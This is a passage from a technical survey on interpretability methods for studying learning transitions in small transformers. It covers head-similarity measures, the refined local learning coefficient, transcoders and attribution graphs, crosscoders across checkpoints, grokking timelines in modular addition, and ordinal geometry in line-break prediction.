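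High similarity also doesn't identify a network that generalizes, since a similarity of 0.99 can occur when a network is about to generalize or when it is failing. With a weight decay of 10, all heads had identical attention patterns, but the network did not generalize. Verma also trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs, five at each of four levels of weight decay. Sixteen kept their accuracy, but in one of the others, similarity rose again to 0.99 as test accuracy fell to 0.46.

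A second measure is the spread across heads of attention entropy, which is how evenly a head distributes its attention. This spread rises as the heads diverge. In networks trained on random labels, its peak still averaged 0.087, so some divergence occurs without any rule to learn. Neither measure shows what the heads do, because two heads with the same attention pattern can move different information. Ablation and patching at the checkpoints where similarity changes most would show whether the heads' roles changed too. Testing whether the change in the heads causes the change in behaviour requires interventions during training, such as resetting heads.

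### The refined local learning coefficient

Wang and colleagues developed a measure for comparing heads that does not need a head type named in advance. The refined local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights of one part of the network. Keep all other weights fixed, and let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of the part's weights that change the loss by less than ε. For very small ε, the coefficient is

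λ = −log₂( vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) )

Suppose the part has a single weight w and the loss rises by w². The allowed range of w is then proportional to √ε, so halving ε shrinks it by a factor of √2 and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if w has no effect, λ is 0. When several weights affect the loss independently, their λ values add up. A head therefore has a higher coefficient when more of its weights must be exactly right.

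The volume is too hard to calculate for a real network, so Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient from samples. They take noisy training steps that change only the head's weights, with a force that pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

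The constant nβ, which sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples, was 30 in their main setting. If the loss at the checkpoint is 3.0 and the average loss over the samples is 4.0, the estimate is 30.

The 16 heads of the two-layer model had similar curves early in training and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, grouped the two second-layer induction heads together and apart from the six multigram heads. This grouping matched the labels from ablation. Multigram heads whose curves ended higher had memorized more sequences. The clusters from the first run were largely the same for three other seeds.

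Measuring the loss on different data shows what a head has specialized in. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on the training text but differed on computer code. Ablation showed that the head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated punctuation and symbols. Wang and colleagues also replaced the text with the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can represent only simple multigrams. The first-layer multigram heads began to lose information about these multigrams in the stage when the previous-token heads formed. This finding prompted the path-patching test on nested brackets described earlier, which showed what had changed.

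The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each estimate used four sequences of 200 noisy steps, or 800 steps per head. Measuring all 16 heads at one checkpoint therefore takes 12,800 steps, about a quarter of the 50,000 in the whole training run if the batches are equally large. Ablation needs only one pass over the test text per head. Wang and colleagues keep the total manageable by spacing their checkpoints more widely later in training.

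The values also need careful interpretation because the theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows a transformer's true coefficients. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their size. Some stage boundaries shifted slightly when they used a different value of nβ.

The coefficient can fall without heads specializing. In the list-sorting network, the coefficient of the whole model fell as the heads divided the vocabulary. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret this fall as a move to a simpler solution. But the coefficient also fell slightly in a network with only one head.

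Measures that take less compute have not yet been shown to be substitutes for the learning coefficient. Verma compared the learning coefficient with the spread of attention entropy at 11 checkpoints of one run and found a correlation of 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82, which is consistent with either no relation or a strong one. The measures that take less compute can be logged throughout training to choose a few checkpoints at which to estimate the learning coefficient.

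## Tracing circuits through learned features

Ablation and patching act on whole heads and neurons. Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. Researchers can instead train an auxiliary network that splits the activations into a larger set of units, called features. Only a few features are active on any input, and ideally each responds to one recognizable pattern, such as the name of a sport.

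The simplest auxiliary network is a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector x, calculates how active each feature is, and rebuilds x from the active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc sets what a feature responds to, and each column of W_dec is the direction the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector. Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², while a penalty keeps most entries of f at zero. The features together form a dictionary, which usually has many more features than x has coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, a dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) has two nonzero coordinates, but the third feature alone can rebuild it with an activity of 5.

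### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input vector, so it describes the network's state at one place. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. Its features approximate what the neurons compute, so a researcher can replace the neurons with these features and trace a signal through them.

A one-layer transformer needs only one transcoder. For deeper models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

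a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream input to the neurons of layer ℓ, a_ℓ contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to 0.

The cross-layer design shortens the path from input to output because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. For one prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps in the model's computation. On a prompt about capital cities, the graph from the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not.

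Transcoders also imitate MLP blocks imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer model. About 88 features were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was 11.5%. When they replaced every MLP block with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, all of which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

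### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the denominators of its normalization layers.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features and freeze the recorded values.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. With this correction, the replacement produces exactly the original output on this prompt.
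4. Draw a node for each input token, active feature, correction and likely output token.
5. Calculate the weight of every edge, prune the graph, and test what is left on the original model.

Freezing makes the effects between features linear. A head with fixed attention weights only multiplies vectors by constants and adds them, so the features' own thresholds are the only nonlinearity left. The edge from feature s to feature t is

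edge = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activity of s, and w_st measures how well the direction s writes matches the direction t reads, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Suppose s has an activity of 2 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and t reads along (1, 0.5). The weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and the edge is 2. If an input token contributes −0.5 and a correction contributes 0.3, t receives 1.8 in total, and it is active if its threshold is below that.

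The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there without an explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. If an output gets 70% of its input from one feature, and that feature gets half of its input from the word "sport", the word's influence along this path is 0.35. They first remove the nodes with the least total influence. The table shows the result for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from remaining nodes that are not errors.

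| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Checking a graph against the original model

The replacement model can produce the right output by a different mechanism than the original, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activity, usually by flipping its sign, and add the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs. They then check whether the effects on later features and on the answer match the graph.

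For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change but not its exact value.

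Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Changes to the replacement model and to the original model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. These differences should be smaller in a one- or two-layer transformer, although Ameisen and colleagues did not test one.

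Frozen attention is a more serious limitation for studying transitions in small transformers. A graph shows what a head moves but not why it attends where it does, and the interventions also keep the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", where an induction head would predict "Sally". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't represent the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". The ability to make that match develops when an induction head forms. Comparing graphs from before and after the transition would therefore reveal a stronger edge from "Sally" but miss the new connection between the previous-token head and the induction head, which edge patching can find.

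Graphs of modular addition would also miss the products that the attention heads compute. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph for each sum contains fixed contributions from the two numbers, and a reader would have to compare many sums to see that the proportions vary.

### A test on a known circuit

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism is largely known. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for this one prompt. It then measured how strongly the most influential features promoted each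 possible year for about 100 starting years.

The graph recovered the main route. Many features lead from the token "11" to the final position, and the most influential ones in late layers promote larger numbers. But the individual features look different from the neurons.

| What the feature promotes | When |
|---|---|
| years above about 60 | for nearly any starting year, so it can promote 62 after 90 |
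| years from about 10 to 30 | only for starting years 6 to 14 |
| years around 11 | only for starting year 11 |
| small numbers, the reverse of the task | for starting years below 27 |
| even numbers | for odd starting years |

The neurons follow a general rule that shifts with the starting year, while several features resemble entries in a lookup table. Someone studying grokking who saw only the feature for starting year 11 could conclude that GPT-2 had memorized an answer for it. Goodfire's feature selection probably contributes to this difference, since a graph for 1711 favours features that respond to 11. Combining graphs for many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Each feature was measured in isolation, and the replication includes no interventions on GPT-2, so it does not establish how much the model depends on any of these features.

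### Interference between features' weights

A graph describes the network on one prompt. To describe it on all prompts, a researcher could use the virtual weight between two features, which is the dot product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Virtual weights can be compared across checkpoints without choosing prompts. But because thousands of features share a residual stream of a few hundred dimensions, nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two features are never active together.

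Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this interference in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on text and computer code. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its 1,024 neurons and rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the predictions worse whenever it affects the output, but other parts of the model override it. Its effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the token's most effective weights.

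Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The remaining weights are still far too many to read as a circuit. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average, which would mean a one-layer model has well over 100 million useful weights.

Turner and colleagues studied a single final checkpoint. During a transition, interference should change whenever the features' directions move, so a large change in a virtual weight is not evidence of a new connection. Ameisen and colleagues reduce the problem by scaling each virtual weight by how strongly the two features are active together. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together then counts as 0. But this correction also removes a connection through which one feature always prevents another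 from becoming active. A circuit that suppresses memorized answers could depend on such connections.

### Separate dictionaries at two checkpoints

To apply attribution graphs to a transition, a researcher would train a transcoder at each of two checkpoints and build graphs for the same prompts. Both graphs for a prompt should trace the logit of the correct answer, because the model's preferred answer changes during the transition. Comparing the edges before pruning is also better, because a feature with the same influence at both checkpoints can fall just above the cut-off in one graph and just below it in the other.

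Unlike neurons, features have no fixed numbers, so feature 17 of one dictionary has no relation to feature 17 of another. Two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint from different seeds can also contain different features, which Barez and colleagues list among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders. Features can be matched by how strongly their activities correlate on the same inputs, but some will have no match for reasons unrelated to the transformer's training. The share of unmatched features between two dictionaries of the same checkpoint gives a baseline for how many would seem new by chance.

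Using one dictionary for all checkpoints avoids having to match features between dictionaries, but it can reconstruct some checkpoints poorly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, at 32 checkpoints. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint failed to reconstruct the early ones. Training a separate dictionary for each checkpoint gave good reconstructions, but with many more active features, and the same feature number did not refer to the same feature across checkpoints.

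Reconstruction error can differ between checkpoints. For example, an MLP block could contribute equally to the correct logit before and after the transition, while the later dictionary reconstructs its output better.

| Checkpoint | MLP contribution | Part through features | Part through error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| after | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The features seem to have more than doubled in importance, although the block's contribution is unchanged. Grokking could plausibly produce this pattern, because a few features may reconstruct five frequencies more easily than thousands of memorized sums. This would bias the analysis toward the result the researcher expects. Reporting the error nodes' share at both checkpoints makes the problem visible. A stronger check is to remove the direction of a supposedly new feature from the original model at both checkpoints.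 If the loss rises equally, the model relied on that direction equally at both checkpoints, and only the dictionary changed.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give each checkpoint c its own encoder and decoder but calculate only one set of feature activities:

f = ReLU( W_enc¹ x₁ + W_enc² x₂ + … + b_enc )

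x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

loss = sum over c of ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + sum over c and i of f_i ‖W_dec,i^c‖

Here x_c is the activation vector of checkpoint c on the same input, and W_dec,i^c is the direction that feature i contributes at that checkpoint. Feature i has the same index at every checkpoint, and the length of its decoder direction indicates how strongly each checkpoint uses it. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the later length divided by the sum of the two lengths, so lengths of 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.75. The value is near 0 for features specific to the earlier checkpoint and near 1 for features specific to the later one.

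The penalty can exaggerate such differences. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which considers models trained on a sequence of tasks, describes how the penalty pushes a feature's decoder weights towards zero for models that do not share the feature. By the formula above, it does the same at checkpoints where the feature is present but weak. Suppose a feature's activity is either 0 or 1, and its true strength at a checkpoint is s. The decoder length x that minimizes (s − x)² + x is s − 0.5, or 0 if s is smaller than 0.5. A feature with strengths of 0.4 and 3 then gets lengths of 0 and 2.5. Its relative norm is 1, which suggests an entirely new feature, while the true strengths would give 0.88. Crosscoders solve the labelling problem but can make a strengthened feature look new.

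### Features across pretraining

Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to the middle layers of three language models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered two or three checkpoints, which they chose by looking for jumps in grammatical accuracy and in the similarity of activations. The Pythia checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia's accuracy at choosing the correct verb form rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%.

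To see which features matter for the task, they estimated at every checkpoint how much removing each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided each estimate by that feature's total across checkpoints.

| Feature in Pythia | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man" as a fragment or noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
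| multi-word nouns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for particular word fragments tended to become less important, and features for grammatical categories more important, even after accuracy had levelled off. The middle checkpoint was useful for the "man" feature, because comparing only the first and last would suggest that little had changed.

Replacing the models' activations with the reconstructed ones usually raised their loss by less than 0.2 nats. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the increase reached about 0.35 nats and more features were never active. The importance estimates rely on gradients, and the labels rely on human judgement. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took roughly 12 hours on one GPU, so covering every checkpoint around a transition would take a lot of GPU time.

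In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also trained crosscoders across pretraining checkpoints. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. Ge and colleagues relate this to a two-stage account in which a model first learns the statistics of its training text and then learns features.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They then matched features whose activities had a correlation of at least 0.5. About 40 times as many new features appeared per step in the first 1,000 steps as later. But the later intervals between checkpoints are 9 to 40 times as long as the first, so if training the autoencoders separately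 caused the same number of features to go unmatched in every comparison, the rate per step would fall by a factor of 9 to 40 without any change in the model.

About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Stecher and colleagues removed all of these features at once and compared the damage with that from removing two groups of similar size. They ranked features by the number of other features whose active tokens each one covers.

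| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| same rank, less persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| lowest rank | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Persistent features mattered most in both models, although the confidence intervals of the first two groups overlap in the smaller one. Strong features are probably also easier to find in each new dictionary, which would make them look more persistent. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, when the weights were random, so a feature can have a match at every checkpoint even if training didn't create it.

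These studies track features but not the connections between them, and Bayazit and colleagues name circuits as a next step. As of October 2026, no published work appears to have compared attribution graphs across a transition in a small transformer. The two standard transitions are poorly suited to this comparison. In the one-layer network for modular addition, no feature can feed into another, so a graph contains only paths from the input tokens through single features to the answer. In the induction circuit, the important change is in the attention weights, which circuit tracing holds fixed. The two-layer transformers in which Power and colleagues first observed grokking would be a better test, because features in their first MLP block can feed into features in the second.

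## One transition analysed with all the methods together

The one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 97 is small enough to analyse with every method. Steps are counted from each run's onset, at step 0, so that the measurements from the 29 runs of Mehendale and Chopra that grokked share one time axis. Steps before the onset are negative. Two of the measurements are losses that Nanda and colleagues designed for networks that add numbers as rotations around a circle.

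### Restricted and excluded loss

For any input, the network's logits form a curve over the possible answers. A Fourier transform splits this curve into waves. The key frequencies are the few that the finished network uses, and they divide the logits into two parts:

logits = key part (waves at the key frequencies) + remainder

Restricted loss is calculated from the key part alone, and excluded loss from the remainder alone. The Fourier solution puts most of its output into the key part. A memorized answer is closer to a spike at one value of c. A spike contains every frequency equally, so removing a few frequencies hardly weakens it.

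The earlier example, 3 + 5 modulo 7, shows the difference. The correct answer is 1. Suppose k = 1 is the only key frequency and the sum is in the training set. The table gives the losses for three invented sets of logits, made from a memorized spike at c = 1 and a wave of the form cos(w(c − 1)). Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 1.95.

| Logits | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
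|---|---|---|---|
| spike of 7 | 0.005 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| spike of 7 and wave of size 4 | 0.0004 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| wave of size 8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.95 |

Restricted loss falls when the wave appears, even though the spike is still intact. Excluded loss does not depend on the wave and rises only when the spike disappears.

The restricted loss of the spike alone is 0.77, well below the loss from guessing, because the spike contains some of the key frequency. The effect is smaller with 97 answers and five key frequencies, but a spike of 20 would still give a restricted loss of about 2.7, compared with 4.6 for guessing. A moderately low restricted loss on training examples is therefore not by itself evidence of a Fourier solution. Calculating the restricted loss on unseen sums avoids this problem, because the network cannot have memorized them.

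The two studies calculate these losses slightly differently. Nanda and colleagues apply the transform over the inputs a and b, and for restricted loss they keep a constant, plus four products of waves for each of their five key frequencies. Mehendale and Chopra apply it over the possible answers c, as in the example, and measure both losses on the training set. Both studies take the key frequencies from a trained network, so the losses can be calculated only after training. To avoid needing a trained network, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating the excluded loss for every frequency separately and taking the largest value.

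### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used the two losses to divide the training of their network, which had a modulus of 113, into three phases. Each epoch is one training step because every step uses the whole training set.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
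| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In this account, the network builds the Fourier solution while its test performance is still poor, and performance improves suddenly when the network loses what it had memorized. The sum of the squared weights falls gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. The embedding also concentrates on fewer frequencies during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues found the same phases with four other seeds. All five networks had memorized their training sets by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

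### The timeline around the onset

Mehendale and Chopra dated most events by a midpoint rule. For each run, they took the 3,000 steps on either side of the onset and found the first checkpoint where a measure had passed the midpoint between its value at the start of this window and its final value. The table gives the average date and standard deviation across the 29 runs.

| Steps from onset | Standard deviation | Event | What it locates |
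|---|---|---|---|
| −20,750 to −6,250 | – | training accuracy reaches 99% (step 250 in every run) | the end of memorization |
| −1,966 | 647 | restricted loss half-way down | the growth of the Fourier solution in the logits |
| −1,888 | 992 | effective rank of W_in starts to fall | the start of compression, after the initial weights have faded |
| −1,026 | 646 | excluded loss half-way up | the weakening of the memorized part |
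| −957 | 328 | output count of W_out half-way down | fewer directions in use from the neurons |
| −862 | 503 | output count of W_in half-way down | fewer directions in use into the neurons |
| −741 | 375 | output count of W_U half-way down | fewer directions in use into the logits |
| 0 | – | test accuracy reaches 95% | the onset |
| +26 | 488 | output count of W_E half-way down | fewer directions in use from the embedding |
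| +905 | 506 | effective rank of W_in falls fastest | the shrinking of directions in the weights |

The date for restricted loss is probably too late, because the window starts after the loss had begun to fall. Three thousand steps before the onset, restricted loss already averaged 2.09, less than half the 4.6 expected from guessing. The leak from memorized spikes cannot explain much of this, since excluded loss averaged 4.8 at the same point and would have been close to zero if the spikes had been intact. The Fourier solution was therefore already contributing to the answers when test accuracy was 16%.

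Excluded loss then rose to 16.6 by 500 steps before the onset, far above the loss from guessing, so the rest of the logits strongly favoured wrong answers. Test accuracy rose from 16% to 82% over the same period. The phases Nanda and colleagues described are less distinct in these runs, since their network's test loss stayed flat while excluded loss was rising. Part of the difference could come from comparing accuracy with loss, because accuracy can improve while a few very wrong answers keep the loss high.

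The two studies also disagree about what the rise in excluded loss means. Nanda and colleagues treat it as part of circuit formation, whereas Mehendale and Chopra interpret it as the removal of memorizing components and assign it to cleanup. Mehendale and Chopra's interpretation describes the measurement better, since excluded loss depends only on the remainder. Reporting which loss moved and when matters more than what the phases are called.

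### Which matrices narrow first

W_out, W_in and W_U narrow as test accuracy rises through about 60%. The embedding narrows around the onset and keeps narrowing afterwards, as Truong observed in other networks. Comparing the runs at a single training step gives the same result without aligning them. At step 12,500, 20 runs had passed their onset and nine had not. The table gives the number of singular directions that carry 99% of each matrix's sum of squares.

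| Matrix | Before own onset (9 runs) | After own onset (20 runs) | Never grokked (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 44.3 | 36.0 | 50 |
| W_in | 72.2 | 32.1 | 86 |
| W_out | 61.7 | 24.2 | 70 |
| W_U | 60.2 | 30.4 | 66 |

The embedding has 19% fewer directions in the runs past their onset, while the other three matrices have 50–61% fewer. Inside the attention heads, the value matrix W_V changes late. In the 14 grokked runs from the first set of seeds, 62% of W_V's total fall in effective rank came after the onset, compared with 22–38% for W_E, W_O, W_in, W_out and W_U. These percentages include the early fading of the initial weights.

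The output count and the effective rank of W_in change at different times, although both describe the same matrix. The count is halfway through its fall 862 steps before the onset, and the effective rank falls fastest 905 steps after it. Weight decay could account for much of this 1,767-step gap, because the outputs can stop depending on a direction well before it has shrunk enough to lower the effective rank. At the transformer's weight decay setting, a direction that the loss no longer maintains halves in size about every 700 steps, so it still has 17% of its original size after 1,767 steps. Mehendale and Chopra did not test this explanation.

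The effective rank of W_in begins to fall when test accuracy is about 34%, and 37% of the fall is complete by the onset.

### How far the order can be trusted

The average dates suggest that W_out narrows 95 steps before W_in, and W_in 121 steps before W_U, but both gaps are shorter than the 250 steps between checkpoints. The standard errors of these averages (standard deviation divided by √29) are 61 steps for W_out, 93 for W_in and 70 for W_U. The order of W_out and W_in could easily be due to chance, and the evidence that W_out precedes W_U is weak. The rise in excluded loss also can't be separated from the narrowing of these three matrices.

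The order of two events is more certain when the gap between them is larger. The restricted loss moves about 940 steps before the excluded loss, and W_U narrows about 770 steps before W_E. Each gap is more than five times its combined uncertainty.

The average order need not hold in every run. In 11 of the 29 runs, the output count of W_E had completed half its fall before the onset. The standard deviations also partly reflect the choice of zero. If one run crosses the 95% threshold unusually late, all its events shift earlier together, which widens every spread without changing the order within the run. Subtracting the two dates within each run removes this shift, so the spread of the differences is a better test of whether W_out narrows before W_in.

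Mehendale and Chopra tested their method for dating the steepest fall on artificial curves. It dated a gradual decline over 1,000 steps exactly, but a sudden drop 500 steps too early. The true delay could therefore be longer than 905 steps, and the steepest fall is unlikely to have come before the onset.

### What each method would conclude alone

A researcher with only one of these methods could reach quite different conclusions about the same runs.

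| Method used alone | Part that seems to change | Apparent timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier IPR of the embedding (how periodic its weights are) | W_E | thousands of steps before the onset, but also in runs that never grok |
| Restricted loss | none in particular, since it uses only the logits | about 2,000 steps before the onset, or earlier |
| Output counts | W_out, W_in and W_U, then W_E | during the rise in test accuracy and at the onset |
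| Effective rank | W_in | mostly after the onset |
| Singular values of W_Q and W_K | no change specific to grokking | – |

The embedding seems to change first by one measure and last by another. The two results can differ because periodic structure can grow in the embedding while many leftover directions still affect the outputs.

The table has no row for individual neurons or heads because Mehendale and Chopra did not date when these changed roles. A researcher could fill this gap for neurons with the variance shares and the ablation by frequency described earlier. Heads need a measure other than singular values, since the architecture fixes the rank of W_Q.

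Nanda and colleagues found a suitable measure in their analysis of the finished network. Because each head has only one query vector, its scores form a lookup table with one entry per number n:

C[n] = (W_K W_E t_n) · (W_Q x_eq)

Here t_n is the token for n, and x_eq is the residual stream at the equals sign. The head gives almost no attention to the equals sign itself, so its attention to a is

A_a = 1 / (1 + exp(C[b] − C[a]))

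In the grokked network, a wave of a single frequency accounted for 92–99% of the variance of C in each of the four heads. Calculating this share at every checkpoint requires only the weights and would show when each head becomes periodic, which the number of singular directions cannot show. The same calculation on runs that never grok would show whether periodic heads are specific to grokking.

Activation patching has to be equally specific in a network this small. Mehendale and Chopra copied the hidden representation from clean runs into runs on inputs corrupted by noise, and accuracy rose from 18.5% to 99.9%. They point out that this recovery is guaranteed in a network with one hidden layer, because the answer depends on the input only through those values. Patching one head, or the neurons of one frequency, is more informative.

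### A counting line in a model that predicts line breaks

In the one grokked transformer that Mehendale and Chopra plotted, projecting the logits onto the strongest frequency places the sums on a ring. Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, studied a transition in which the geometric structure is a line. A small transformer learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line of text already contains.

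Chaudhari found an abrupt transition, which coincided with the onset of accurate line-break prediction. At the same time, the internal vectors for different character counts arranged themselves in order along a one-dimensional curve, called an ordinal manifold. A researcher can look for such a curve at any checkpoint:

1. Average the residual-stream vectors of all positions with the same character count, which gives one vector per count.
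2. Find the directions along which these averages vary most (principal component analysis).
3. Check whether the position along the main direction increases with the count.
4. Remove those directions from the residual stream and measure the loss and the probability of a line break.

Chaudhari did the equivalent of the last step throughout training. Removing the subspace that carries the character count had no effect early on, but as the manifold formed, it increasingly raised the loss and made the model predict fewer line breaks. This ablation corresponds to excluded loss in modular addition, since both measure how well the model performs without the final structure. A counterpart to restricted loss would keep only the counting subspace and test whether it is enough for the task.

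If the subspace comes from the final checkpoint, the ablation's lack of effect early in training could mean either that the model does not count characters yet or that it counts them along other directions. Finding the subspace again at each checkpoint would distinguish the two. The ablation also shows that predictions depend on the manifold, which is a weaker claim than Chaudhari's conclusion that the manifold's emergence primarily drives the transition.

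Chaudhari connects the transition to the weights through a saddle escape. A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Training can stay near such a point for a long time and then leave it quickly. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, and the loss ½(1 − uv)² has a saddle at u = v = 0, where the loss curves downward in the direction in which both weights grow together. The loss along this direction curves upward once the weights approach 1, so the negative curvature is temporary.

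With two equal weights of initial size α and very small training steps, the time until both reach 0.9 is

| α | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.6 |

When the weights form matrices, the escape can follow a few singular directions, so the change in the weights has low rank. Chaudhari reports signs of this escape in the line-break model: the updates to the attention weights had low rank, a direction of negative curvature appeared temporarily, and each reduction in the size of the initial weights in the sweep made the transition slower.

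Low-rank updates alone would be weak evidence, since Xu found that updates in modular arithmetic were more concentrated in runs that only memorized. They are more convincing when combined with the temporary negative curvature and the effect of the initial scale. This evidence also comes from updates to the attention weights, whereas the clearest changes in modular addition are in the matrices around the neurons and are visible in the weights themselves.

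An ordinal line can fade after it forms. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with about 50,000 weights to compare entities from a ranked chain. Training accuracy levelled off almost immediately. Later, the embeddings began to line up by rank, and accuracy on comparisons outside the training distribution rose with them. Both then declined as training continued with the same weight decay. A timeline needs checkpoints from the peak and from later in training to show how clear the line became and how it declined.

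Projecting onto too few directions can also hide structure. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that the averages for different character counts form a rough helix. As the count grows, the averages rotate in the plane of two of the three main directions and increase almost steadily along the third. A plot of only the third direction would show a line, without the rotation.

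### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss falls while test accuracy is low | The Fourier solution is growing, or memorized spikes are leaking into the key frequencies | Calculate restricted loss on unseen sums and in runs that never grok |
| Excluded loss rises while training loss stays low | The memorized part is weakening and the network relies on the key frequencies | Remove the same number of other frequencies |
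| Accuracy count falls but output count does not | The margin is growing | Plot the margin at each checkpoint |
| Output count falls before effective rank | The outputs no longer depend on directions that are still present in the weights | Save later checkpoints and plot the singular values |
| Effective rank falls but output count does not | The initial weights are fading, or a few strong directions are growing | Compare with runs that have the same weight decay but never grok |
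| Query and key matrices have the same low rank in every run | The architecture sets the rank | Fit a wave to each head's lookup table |
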